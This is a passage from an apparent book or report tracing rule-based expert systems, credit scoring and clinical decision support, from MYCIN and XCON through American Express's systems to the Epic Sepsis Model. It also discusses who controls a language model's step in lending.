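An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed with each other. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received to these prescriptions.

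Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. In the table, a prescription is acceptable if a judge considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
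|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (range) | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist, on ten cases. This is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as the specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better. The judges also disagreed considerably. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges chose the same, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected its advice. The treatment given by the hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they achieved this by prescribing broadly. They used two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

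Despite this result, no hospital used MYCIN on its wards, and the team never carried out the ward trial it had planned. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which the hospital's other computers could have answered. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's may not have needed help with antibiotics, and in any case didn't want it. Funding for the medical side ended after three years, and work on the infection rules stopped in 1978. The team had assumed that a proven need and a program that performed well would be enough, and later called this naive.

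### XCON and the cost of maintenance

McDermott developed XCON, originally called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University, and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using it regularly in its factories in January 1980. DEC's customers ordered computers by choosing from a long list of parts, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. XCON corrected each order and drew diagrams showing how its 90 or so components fitted together (McDermott, *R1*, 1981). It used forward chaining because the whole order was available at the start.

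The version that DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules. According to Polit's insider account, *R1 And Beyond*, the DEC engineers who took over the program didn't know the language it was written in, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and by the mid-1980s it had 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC set up a fourteen-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

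Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Much of this work was unavoidable, because DEC kept changing its products. But each rule change could also affect other rules. In the bank example, adding one rule made the outcome depend on the order in which rules were selected. A set of 6,200 rules contains more than 19 million pairs. Most pairs have no facts in common, but maintainers must know which ones do.

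The MYCIN team had run into the same problem on a smaller scale. Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, gave some of them very low certainty factors and relied on them to add up. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just under the 0.2 threshold above which MYCIN takes a conclusion into account, but a third brings the total to 0.27. A colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance. Each rule made sense by itself, but its effect depended on other rules that its author might never have read.

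DEC's knowledge of its products was too complex for one person to maintain. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that the project divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. DEC also developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. The system was probably still worth the effort. The teaching notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* put the savings at $25 million a year, although it is unclear who calculated that figure.

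### From expert systems to rules engines

Expert systems were expensive and hard for non-programmers to use, and by the 1990s many companies had lost interest in them. The technology survived under another name. ADTmag's 2002 trade report *Business rules are back* quotes the research firm Gartner as saying the technology had returned from a "near-death experience". Vendors now sold it as a way for companies to manage their own policies.

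ILOG is a typical example. It began in 1987 as one of the first expert-system companies, according to the *BRE Family Tree* by BIZRULES, a consultancy allied with several vendors. ILOG rewrote its rule engine for C++ in 1993 and for Java in 1997, and IBM bought the company in 2008. Fair Isaac, which had sold the first commercial scorecards, acquired a rival rules engine, Blaze Advisor, through a merger with HNC Software agreed in 2002.

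A company's policies are easier to write as rules than a doctor's judgment is. For example, a loan either exceeds the limit or doesn't, so the rule needs no certainty factor. If a decision involves an uncertain estimate, a separate model such as a scorecard can calculate it and pass it to the rules as another fact.

The change of use also made Rete less important. Norton argues in *Decisioning* that business transactions are the kind of problem Forgy advised against using Rete for. Each loan application brings a completely new set of facts, so the engine can reuse little from the last one. Norton runs a competing software company and has an interest in saying this, but his argument follows from Forgy's own conditions. He also cites an analyst's survey in which new vendors offered only engines that run rules in a fixed sequence, while established vendors had added this as an option.

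### Decision tables and the DMN standard

Programmers were using decision tables before there were expert systems. Each row of a table is one rule, and the columns hold the conditions and the result. The nurse's bank could write part of its policy like this:

| Score | Employment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | Any | Decline |
| 620 to 679 | Any | Refer to an underwriter |
| 680 or above | Stable | Approve |
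| 680 or above | Unstable | Refer to an underwriter |

Three score ranges and two kinds of employment make six combinations, and the table covers each exactly once. Software can check this automatically, which is much harder with thousands of separate rules. If a manager adds a row at the bottom that declines everyone with unstable employment, it conflicts with the two rows that refer such applicants to an underwriter.

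Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard that the Object Management Group first published in 2015, requires a table's author to specify how to treat such conflicts. If the table allows only one matching row, the overlap is an error. If the table uses the first matching row, the manager's new row never has an effect, because the rows above it cover everyone. DMN also has diagrams that show which decisions feed into others. In this example, a separate table could decide whether employment is stable and pass the answer to the table above.

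These diagrams give some order to a large, flat collection of rules. *Do You Recall When Business Rules Management Was All The Rage?*, from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), makes this case for decision modelling, in which rules "only have meaning in the context of a decision". FICO changed its description of Blaze Advisor from a business rules management system to a decision rules management system to reflect this view.

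### Changing rules without changing the program

Keeping rules outside the program code lets a company change a policy without rebuilding the software that relies on it. Providence Washington Insurance, an ILOG customer described in the ADTmag report, had a program that quoted prices to insurance agents. When the program needed a decision, it sent a message to the rules engine and received the answer.

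The nurse's bank can also number each version of its table and give it an effective date. Suppose version 8 raises the approval cutoff from 680 to 690 on 1 March. The bank must decide which version applies to an application that arrived on 27 February but reaches the engine on 3 March. If the bank saves version 7 and the data from each application decided under it, it can later rerun those applications and reproduce the original decisions.

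Before the change takes effect, staff can run a regression test to check that it alters only what it was meant to alter. They put last year's applications through both versions of the rules and list every case with a different result. Only applicants with stable employment and scores from 680 to 689 should be on the list. If someone with a score of 640 appears, the edit contains a mistake. Any difference must come from the edit, because the same version of the rules always gives the same result for the same facts.

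Vendors also promised that business staff would be able to edit the rules themselves. The companies that ADTmag interviewed had only partly achieved this. At STW Fixed Income Management, an investment firm, users could write the simpler rules, but technical staff still had to define the data and totals that the rules used. At the Westfield Group, an insurer in Ohio, the new system cut the time to issue a policy from two weeks to overnight. Business staff specified the rules but developers wrote them, and Paul Armborst, an analyst there, doubted that users would know how to test a rule even if they could write one. He said that a new rule needed very little testing as long as it didn't depend on another rule, but XCON's maintainers would have had to search thousands of rules to confirm that it didn't.

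## How lenders combined rules with scores, and who gained control

A lender with both a scorecard and a set of rules must decide how to combine them. Each step of a workflow settles some cases and passes on the rest, so whoever sets one step also decides which cases reach the next.

### Rules before and after the score

Lenders had rules long before they had scores. In the 1950s they exchanged rules of thumb at trade conferences, and Poon quotes several from the proceedings. In 1951 the president of the National Retail Credit Association recommended a second look at anyone whose monthly payments would exceed 25 percent of income. In 1955 a finance company executive from Chicago said that car buyers should put at least a third down and take no more than 24 months to pay. A rules engine could apply both today, referring applicants to a person if their payments would exceed 25 percent of income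 and rejecting car loans longer than 24 months.

Lenders usually apply eligibility rules before the score because the rules are cheap to check and the law requires some of them. If the nurse lives outside the bank's area, the bank can turn her down without paying for her credit report. But a mistaken rule can last for decades because it prevents the loans that would reveal the mistake. A lender that limits loans to 24 months, for example, has no 36-month loans to compare them with.

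A score can also be one condition in a rule. In the decision table of the nurse's bank, a score of 680 leads to approval only if her employment is stable. The rules engine therefore needs the score. If it can't read the statistician's model directly, a programmer has to rewrite the model in the engine's language and may copy a weight wrongly. Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML), a standard file format, avoids this. The statistician's software writes the model's inputs and weights to a file, which the engine reads to calculate the score. FICO's *Nice review of some business rules products* lists PMML import among the additions to version 6.5 of its engine, Blaze Advisor, along with tools for regression testing. Regression testing is useful with PMML import because loading a new model file can change thousands of decisions without anyone editing a rule.

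Rules applied after the score determine what the lender does with it. For example, a lender might refuse any loan above 40 percent of the applicant's yearly income, or refer every application with a fraud warning for review, whatever the score. If such rules stop 30 of every 100 applicants who pass the cutoff, they contain a good part of the lender's policy, and someone who reviewed only the scorecard would miss it.

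The width of the referral band depends on staffing as well as risk. Suppose the nurse's bank receives 1,000 applications a day and 200 of them fall in the band. An underwriter can read 20 files a day, so the bank needs ten underwriters. If two leave, 40 files a day pile up until the bank hires replacements or narrows the band. Narrowing the band changes who gets a loan, even if the manager sees it as a staffing decision.

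### Champion and challenger

A regression test shows which decisions a new policy would change, but not whether the new decisions are better. To find out, the lender has to try the policy on real applicants. Poon traces the usual method to Fair Isaac, which developed what it called champion-challenger races in the 1980s. The current strategy, the champion, still handles most cases. A random share goes to the new strategy, the challenger, and the lender compares the results once it knows the outcomes. The selection has to be random because a challenger tried only at the best branch would get better results due to that branch's customers.

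Suppose the nurse's bank suspects that its underwriters add little for applicants scoring 660 to 679, the top of the referral band. The champion strategy sends these applicants to an underwriter, and the challenger approves them all. The table gives invented results per 1,000 applicants, using the earlier figures of $100 earned on a good loan and $2,000 lost on a bad one.

| | Champion: underwriter decides | Challenger: approve all |
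|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 600 | 1,000 |
| Bad loans | 12 | 30 |
| Earned on good loans | $58,800 | $97,000 |
| Lost on bad loans | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Underwriters' time, at $30 a case | $30,000 | $0 |
| Net result | $4,800 | $37,000 |

The underwriters in this example have some skill, since only 2 percent of the loans they approve go bad. Because the groups are random, the challenger's 1,000 loans should include about 400 that an underwriter would have refused, and about 18 of these, or 4.5 percent, go bad. But even those 400 loans earn slightly more than they lose, so the bank gains nothing from the underwriters' work. The challenger group could easily have had 20 or 40 bad loans by luck. With 40, the challenger would still come out ahead, but by $11,200 instead of $32,200.

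A lender can use a test like this to find out how well its referral band works and to obtain some of the missing outcomes. But it has to wait a year or more for loans to go bad, and someone must first decide what counts as winning. An executive responsible only for credit losses would keep the champion, which has fewer bad loans.

### The Authorizer's Assistant

American Express built two systems that combined these arrangements. In the 1980s its main computer approved most card charges automatically. It referred a charge to an employee, called an authorizer, if the cardholder had not paid earlier charges or if the size or frequency of the charges suggested fraud. According to *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, a 2018 Harvard student essay, shops had to telephone the company about large purchases, and the authorizer had to decide quickly. The relevant facts could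 come from as many as 13 databases.

The Authorizer's Assistant was an expert system for these referred charges. According to Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, it retrieved the cardholder's past transactions and applied rules drawn from experienced authorizers. If it needed more information, it gave the authorizer polite questions to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then recommended approving or declining the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one.

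*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) explains that the expert system could also settle some charges without an authorizer. The system sent the rest to an authorizer with its advice. A charge could therefore go from the main computer to the expert system and then to an authorizer.

In validation tests, the Authorizer's Assistant handled 96.5 percent of transactions correctly, against an average of 85 percent for human authorizers, and it was usually much faster. Kingston does not explain how the testers decided which answers were correct. If they used the judgment of senior authorizers, the test shows that the system followed expert policy more consistently than the average employee did, but not that the policy prevented losses. The company also could not easily check its refusals against outcomes, because a declined charge never became a debt.

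The system also lacked common sense. It could not draw any conclusion from the name of the shop or restaurant, or allow for an explanation such as "It's winter, and my wife has had a baby prematurely". An authorizer could do both, but the shop's name is a better reason to overrule the system because the company can verify it, just as anyone could check the broken leg in Meehl's example. The company can't verify a story told over the telephone, and a thief with a stolen card can tell one too.

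American Express staff have given two dates for the system's introduction. Marilyn Stark, the director in charge of it, told Hernandez (2001, *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*) that it went into production in the last quarter of 1988. Dzierzanowski and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company, say production across the United States began in November 1989. The dates may refer to different stages.

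The first prototype took almost six months to build and had 520 rules, according to a Computerworld article quoted in Wiseman's *Authorization Assistance* (2003). By 2001, Stark counted more than 3,000 rules in the core application and about 35,000 in the whole system, and said the original ones were still in use. Richard Barfus, whose company had developed the system under an earlier name, told Hernandez that only five people maintained it. If so, the system avoided the maintenance burden that DEC had with XCON, but the staffing figure comes from the vendor, not from Stark.

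### The Credit Assistant

The Credit Assistant, which American Express introduced in 1991, helped employees review existing accounts instead of single charges. Statistical models searched the accounts for signs of risk, such as late payments, and put the worrying accounts in a queue. When an analyst opened one, the Credit Assistant applied its rules and recommended what to do, from looking again in a few weeks to cancelling the card.

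This division made good use of both methods. The models could compare large numbers of accounts by risk, while the rules covered matters that a risk estimate couldn't, such as which collection methods were legal in Minnesota and which in Maine. The rules also kept track of each case, since different analysts might review an account a dozen or more times over a period of weeks. If one analyst had telephoned the cardholder without success, the rules helped the next one choose between a letter, a fax and another call. One component worked out why the statistical models had picked the account, presumably because an analyst could do little with an unexplained warning.

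Before the Credit Assistant, an analyst needed an average of 22 transactions on the company's computer to resolve a case. Afterwards, a single transaction could retrieve and summarise the data, annotate the account and give advice. Dr. Dobb's' *AI at AmEx* reports that the company estimated a 20 percent rise in productivity and savings of at least $1.4 million a year. Productivity rose much less than the number of transactions fell, which suggests that looking things up was only a modest part of the analysts' work.

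Managers also had a control panel that allowed them to let the system resolve certain cases without a person when volumes were unexpectedly high. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list this among the system's strengths, and it probably did prevent backlogs. But it meant that the amount of human review could depend on how busy the office was. Suppose that on an ordinary day the system settles 300 accounts and analysts review 700. If a recession doubles the total to 2,000 and analysts can still review only 700, the system must settle the other 1,300. About 700 of those would normally have gone to analysts, and the system would be settling them in a recession, when rules based on past experience are most likely to be wrong.

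A manager could widen the system's authority from the panel, but correcting a rule took longer because rule changes had to wait for a scheduled mainframe release. After the launch, the company's system development group took responsibility for all changes, so the analysts who had supplied the expertise did not control the rules.

### X-MATE and the branch managers

American Express wanted to handle more cases with the staff it had. A large British building society, a type of mutual lender that specialises in mortgages, wanted fewer of its borrowers to default. Within certain guidelines, local branch managers could accept or reject applications almost entirely as they saw fit, so head office found it hard to control quality. Kingston's *X-MATE* describes the expert system that Hewlett Packard and the University of Edinburgh developed for the society. The developers got their rules mainly from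 experts at head office and interviewed only one or two of the people who would use the system.

X-MATE compared each applicant with three kinds of people who tended to fall behind on payments: those who managed money badly, those whose income was likely to fall, and those who never intended to pay. For example, one rule flagged applicants as high risk if they were about to become self-employed and expected to earn much more. Each rule that applied added to a total risk score, and the society could change the scores at which it referred or rejected an application.

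The system checked the cheapest information first, beginning with rules that needed only the application form. If the total passed a threshold, the system applied further rules to the results of an automated credit search. If it then passed a second threshold, the system had the user check the applicant's documents. Most applicants would presumably never reach that stage.

X-MATE was in effect a scorecard whose points came from experts instead of data. Dawes's results suggest that such a card could rank applicants reasonably well, even with rough points, if the experts chose the right facts. But the total had no known relation to the odds of default, so the society couldn't calculate a break-even cutoff the way a lender with a fitted scorecard can.

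The developers tested the application-form rules on mortgages the society had granted in the previous few years. X-MATE identified some of those that had ended in repossession, and it did not advise rejecting any whose borrowers were still paying. This is encouraging, but the test did not count referring a good applicant to a person as an error. X-MATE might have referred many of them, which would have taken time and left those decisions to human discretion. The society was reorganising and had not put X-MATE into use when Kingston wrote, so he had no evidence of how branch managers would respond to it.

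### From personal judgment to a number

X-MATE was meant to limit local discretion, an aim much older than expert systems. Josh Lauer, a media scholar who wrote *Creditworthy*, says in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* that credit managers at banks and department stores used to judge whether a person seemed organised, mature and responsible. Marron (2007), in *‘Lending by numbers’*, adds that department-store staff noted whether applicants looked "shifty" or "flashy", and asked other local shops about them.

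Head offices began to take over some of these judgments before anyone used statistics. In the 1920s and 1930s, stores introduced standard customer files and codes. Mail-order firms such as Sears stopped relying on local attorneys to investigate applicants and instead had a specialist credit manager assess questionnaires that customers sent in.

Executives still had trouble getting staff to follow their policies. Poon quotes a 1965 handbook for credit managers that described credit policy as "commonly informal and unwritten". A bank vice-president from Scranton warned in 1957 that when a loan officer died or fell seriously ill, a bank could discover that all its credit information had been in his head. Writing the policy down helped, but loan officers had to interpret it. If told to reduce losses, one officer might refuse young applicants and another might ask for larger down payments.

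With a scorecard, the executive could issue a cutoff score instead. Fair Isaac suggested setting the first cutoff either to make as many loans as before with fewer defaults, or to make more loans at the same default rate. The executive made this choice once for the whole company. Later the paper card disappeared too. By 2007, as Poon wrote in her earlier chapter, scorecards were part of software that connected statisticians, data stores, risk managers and marketing campaigns.

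Poon concludes that the scorecard was a tool for executive control, and that the usual description of it as a way to predict people's behaviour is misleading. Fair Isaac's founders came from operations research, a field that began with scientists advising military commanders on decisions. A profile of Poon by the research institute Data & Society summarises her view of scoring as "a technology of process automation". On this view, an early scorecard described how loans turned out when a particular lender handled them in its usual way. A borrower might respond better to one company's polite telephone calls than to another's stern letters. But the scorecard contained only facts about the applicant, so it hid the lender's part in the outcome and the risk seemed to belong entirely to the borrower.

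This argument explains well why Fair Isaac built a separate card for each lender, and why a lender that changes its collection methods may find its scores less reliable. But Poon separates control from prediction too sharply. An executive can control losses by moving the cutoff only if people with lower scores default more often. The general-purpose scores that came later also worked for many lenders, so a good deal of the risk must depend on the borrower rather than the lender. Poon also relies heavily on interviews with former Fair Isaac staff and on trade publications, which are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell but weaker evidence of how closely branch staff followed the scores.

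Control helps explain why lenders adopted scoring. They showed little interest at first, because few borrowers defaulted and lenders worried more about operating costs. But by 1990, according to a survey article cited by Marron, 82 percent of banks used scoring. Its advocates promised greater accuracy. A representative of Fair Isaac estimated that scoring was 20 to 30 percent better than human judgment at telling good risks from bad, but independent evidence was scarce. Lenders could more easily see that scoring was fast and consistent and gave management closer control of lending policy.

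Scoring also gave lenders a legal defence. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and later amendments prohibited American lenders from discriminating by sex, race and several other characteristics. A lender with a scorecard could produce a record of exactly how it reached a decision, which was much harder when the decision rested on a loan officer's impression. Fair Isaac had opposed the limits Congress imposed on the facts a scorecard could use, but Poon argues that the law encouraged lenders to buy scorecards because they were the best way to show compliance. Legislators also gained some control, because they could ban a question from a scorecard and check that it was gone, which they could not do with a loan officer's private reasoning.

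Statisticians gained influence that was harder to see. Marron notes that a score looks objective but depends on many human choices, including how to group the answers and what counts as default. Durand's banks had differed over what counts as a bad loan, but an executive who saw only a finished score would not know about such choices. Marron adds that the specialists who found weaknesses in scoring models also offered to fix them, so lenders kept needing their services.

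### What happened to the clerks' work

Fair Isaac's scorecard replaced part of the judgment expected of clerks. The company didn't design it to replace the clerks themselves, and the early card gave them an extra task. The expert systems at American Express went further and took over whole cases. Computerworld reported that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers and saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

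American Express may have avoided hiring some of those 700 people, rather than laying them all off. Its business was growing, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues say that these systems supported growth while holding down expenses. Writers at the time paid little attention to the effect on jobs. In 1988 a Los Angeles Times review of *The Rise of the Expert Company*, an enthusiastic book about expert systems, complained that the book had only "one vague paragraph" on workers whom computers would replace.

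The work left to authorizers changed too. They had previously formed their own view of a difficult charge. Now the system gave them a recommendation and the policy behind it, and they had to go against that recommendation to decide otherwise. The company also expected training to be shorter, which was an advantage for a large employer. But the rules had come from authorizers with years of practice, and staff who spend those years reading recommendations may not acquire the same knowledge. The company would then have fewer experts to consult when the rules need replacing.

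American Express eventually replaced the rules with models trained on its transaction data. The company said it was investing in machine learning to assist employees, not to automate their jobs. According to the student essay published by Harvard, fraud detection had nonetheless gone from fully manual, to manual with an expert system's help, to fully automatic. Each stage had looked like assistance to the people who introduced it, so a lender's first use of a system is a poor guide to how much human work will remain twenty years later.

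### Who would control a language model's step

Suppose the nurse's bank uses an LLM to sort her explanation for four months out of work into a category that earns points on the scorecard. She writes that her contract at a clinic ended and she decided to take the summer off before looking for another job. Either "lost job" or "left voluntarily" would be a reasonable category.

The answer may depend on one sentence in the prompt, the bank's written instructions to the model. She counts as having lost her job if the model is told to classify by how the last job ended, but as having left voluntarily if it is told to classify by why the gap lasted so long. If "left voluntarily" is worth 40 points less, her score is 615 instead of 655, and the bank declines her without an underwriter seeing her file. Whoever wrote the prompt has then changed the outcome without changing the scorecard or the cutoff,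 perhaps without knowing how many points each category is worth.

Before score cutoffs, executives issued policies in words and loan officers interpreted them. Cutoffs removed the need for interpretation, but a bank brings it back when it instructs a model to "be cautious about unexplained gaps". Using one model is somewhat more consistent than relying on dozens of officers who each have their own idea of caution. But an executive can ask a loan officer how she understood the policy and correct her, while the bank has to run many cases through a model and look at the results to learn how it applies the instruction.

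If a language model only extracts facts from the file, the person who sets the cutoff keeps most of the power. The bank can see which category the model chose, how many points that category earned and how it applied the rules to the total. If the model instead reads the whole file and recommends approval or refusal, there may be no cutoff to set. Most of the policy is then in the prompt and in what the model learned in training.

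That training gives the vendor some of the control. Fair Isaac also decided the weights on its scorecards, but once a lender had the card, the weights stayed the same until the lender replaced it. American Express likewise ran its original rules for at least thirteen years. If a bank rents access to a language model, the vendor can withdraw the model or change it, and after a change the same prompt may produce different categories. The bank can reduce its dependence on the vendor by keeping a copy of an exact version and running it on its own computers, though it still won't have chosen what the model learned.

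The operations manager may matter as much as any of them. The nurse's bank could build something like American Express's control panel, with a setting that makes the model's recommendation final whenever the underwriters fall behind. In a busy month, that setting could affect more applicants than a change to the prompt. If the bank requires senior approval to move the cutoff by 20 points, it should require the same approval to change the setting or the prompt. It can also test a new prompt as a challenger on a random share of applications before using it for everyone.

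## How statistical judgment entered medical decision support

A bank can decide most credit applications by score, but a hospital nearly always leaves the decision about a patient to a clinician. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient, so it can help only by changing what a clinician does. MYCIN was never used on a ward, but other designs were, including programs that calculate the probability of each diagnosis, rules that run whenever a patient's record changes, and scores that set off an alarm.

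### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, a common problem. The problem suited a computer well because seven diagnoses covered 97 percent of the patients, and surgeons often learned the correct diagnosis quickly by operating.

The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For each disease it calculated

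how common the disease is × share of its patients with symptom 1 × share with symptom 2 × …

and then scaled the results so that they added up to 100 percent. In the first Leeds trial, 85 patients turned out to have appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain that needed no surgery, so before any questions the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were 0.57 to 1. Suppose that pain moving to the lower right occurs in 70 percent of patients with appendicitis and 20 percent of the others. (The symptom figures are invented.) This symptom multiplies the odds by 3.5, to 2 to 1. If loss of appetite occurs in 80 and 50 percent, it multiplies them by another 1.6. The odds are now 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76 percent if these are the only two possibilities.

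A scorecard's weights of evidence do the same calculation with logarithms. De Dombal's program had no regression to correct for overlapping symptoms, but allowing for the overlap did not significantly improve accuracy for abdominal pain.

The team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients at the General Infirmary at Leeds. They entered the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in the middle of training, had recorded on first seeing each patient, and they didn't show the program's results to the doctors in charge. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8 percent of cases. Registrars were correct in 77.0 percent, and the most senior doctor to see each patient in 79.6 percent, although that doctor often came hours later, when the signs were clearer. The senior doctors wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, and the program in 6. Of the 85 real cases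 of appendicitis, the program missed one and the senior doctors missed ten.

When the trial grew to 552 patients, the doctors improved, which was less expected. The share of appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36 percent to 4 percent, and surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their old levels. The doctors had evidently not acquired a lasting skill, and it was unclear whether the program's probabilities or the discipline of collecting data for it had helped them.

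*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger test in eight British hospitals, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. The program did far worse than in Leeds. Its top diagnosis was right in 68.2 percent of the cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Doctors skipped some obvious cases, and including those would have raised the figure to just over 70 percent. The paper attributes the poorer results to having junior doctors, rather than registrars, supply the findings. If an inexperienced doctor misses abdominal tenderness, the program multiplies by the wrong number.

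The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6 percent of cases before the program arrived and 65.3 percent afterward. The rate of burst appendixes fell by half. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The study compared one period with the next, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed, though the trends were similar in all the hospitals.

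Four of the hospitals also tried to separate the program's effect from that of its paperwork. Doctors who only filled in the structured form, with its fixed list of questions about symptoms and signs, went from 45.7 to 56.7 percent correct. Those who also used the computer reached 64.8 percent. A large part of the benefit therefore came from the form, without any calculation of probabilities. A structured form doesn't always help, however. At Mora Hospital in Sweden, 54 percent of first diagnoses were correct with one, compared with 58 percent the year before it was introduced (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015, *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*).

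In a survey after the eight-hospital trial, 94 percent of the doctors who replied wanted the program to be more widely available. But where the trial encouraged immediate computer advice, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5 percent of cases, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6 percent. Nearly a third of those surveyed said the program took too long to use when they were busy.

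Few hospitals can spare a research assistant once a trial is over. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after twelve months, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). Acceptance during a trial was therefore a poor guide to acceptance afterwards, even for a program that seemed to improve care.

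### Rules triggered by the patient record

De Dombal's program ran only when someone entered a case. The HELP system, which LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City developed from the late 1960s, kept its rules in the same computer as the patients' records, so a new laboratory result or prescription could trigger a rule without anyone asking for advice or re-entering the data.

Other hospitals could not easily copy such rules, because each had its own computer system. In 1989 researchers met at the Arden Homestead, a conference centre in New York State, to agree on a common format. The result, the Arden Syntax, puts each decision in a separate file called a medical logic module. A module for digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low, might contain these parts:

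| Part of the module | Content |
|---|---|
| Evoke | A doctor orders digoxin |
| Data | The patient's most recent potassium result |
| Logic | Continue if the result is below 3.5 |
| Action | Show the doctor a warning with the result and its date |

The module also lists its author, version, purpose and medical references, so a hospital knows whom to ask when the rule seems wrong. Most modules make a single decision independently, so a hospital can add or remove a module with less risk of the side effects that troubled XCON's maintainers.

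Sharing Arden modules was still harder than the format's designers had hoped. The standard can express "below 3.5" the same way everywhere, but hospitals may store potassium under different codes, and some may keep blood and urine results together. The modules put references to local data in curly braces, and each hospital has to rewrite them. A mistake there can stop a rule from ever firing without anyone noticing.

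A rule like this contains expert judgment but no statistics. It applies the same limit to frail and robust patients, and to patients already receiving potassium. Clinicians dismiss many such warnings. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies of software that checks for dangerous drug combinations, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed what they prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction fell by an estimated 14 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 44 percent fall to a 34 percent rise. The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, and there is surprisingly little of it, given that almost every hospital has this software.

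### The Epic Sepsis Model

A learned score can weigh many facts together instead of testing one limit at a time. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, seems a good use for such a score because early treatment saves lives but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, like a modern scorecard, but Epic kept its details private.

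Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were as follows.

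| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and set off an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent developed sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

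In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained why the Michigan team's figures differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The two sides had counted different things, as Durand's banks had with bad loans, but only the Michigan team tested whether clinicians could learn something new from the model.

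Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they chose a cutoff for each that would catch 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

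| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
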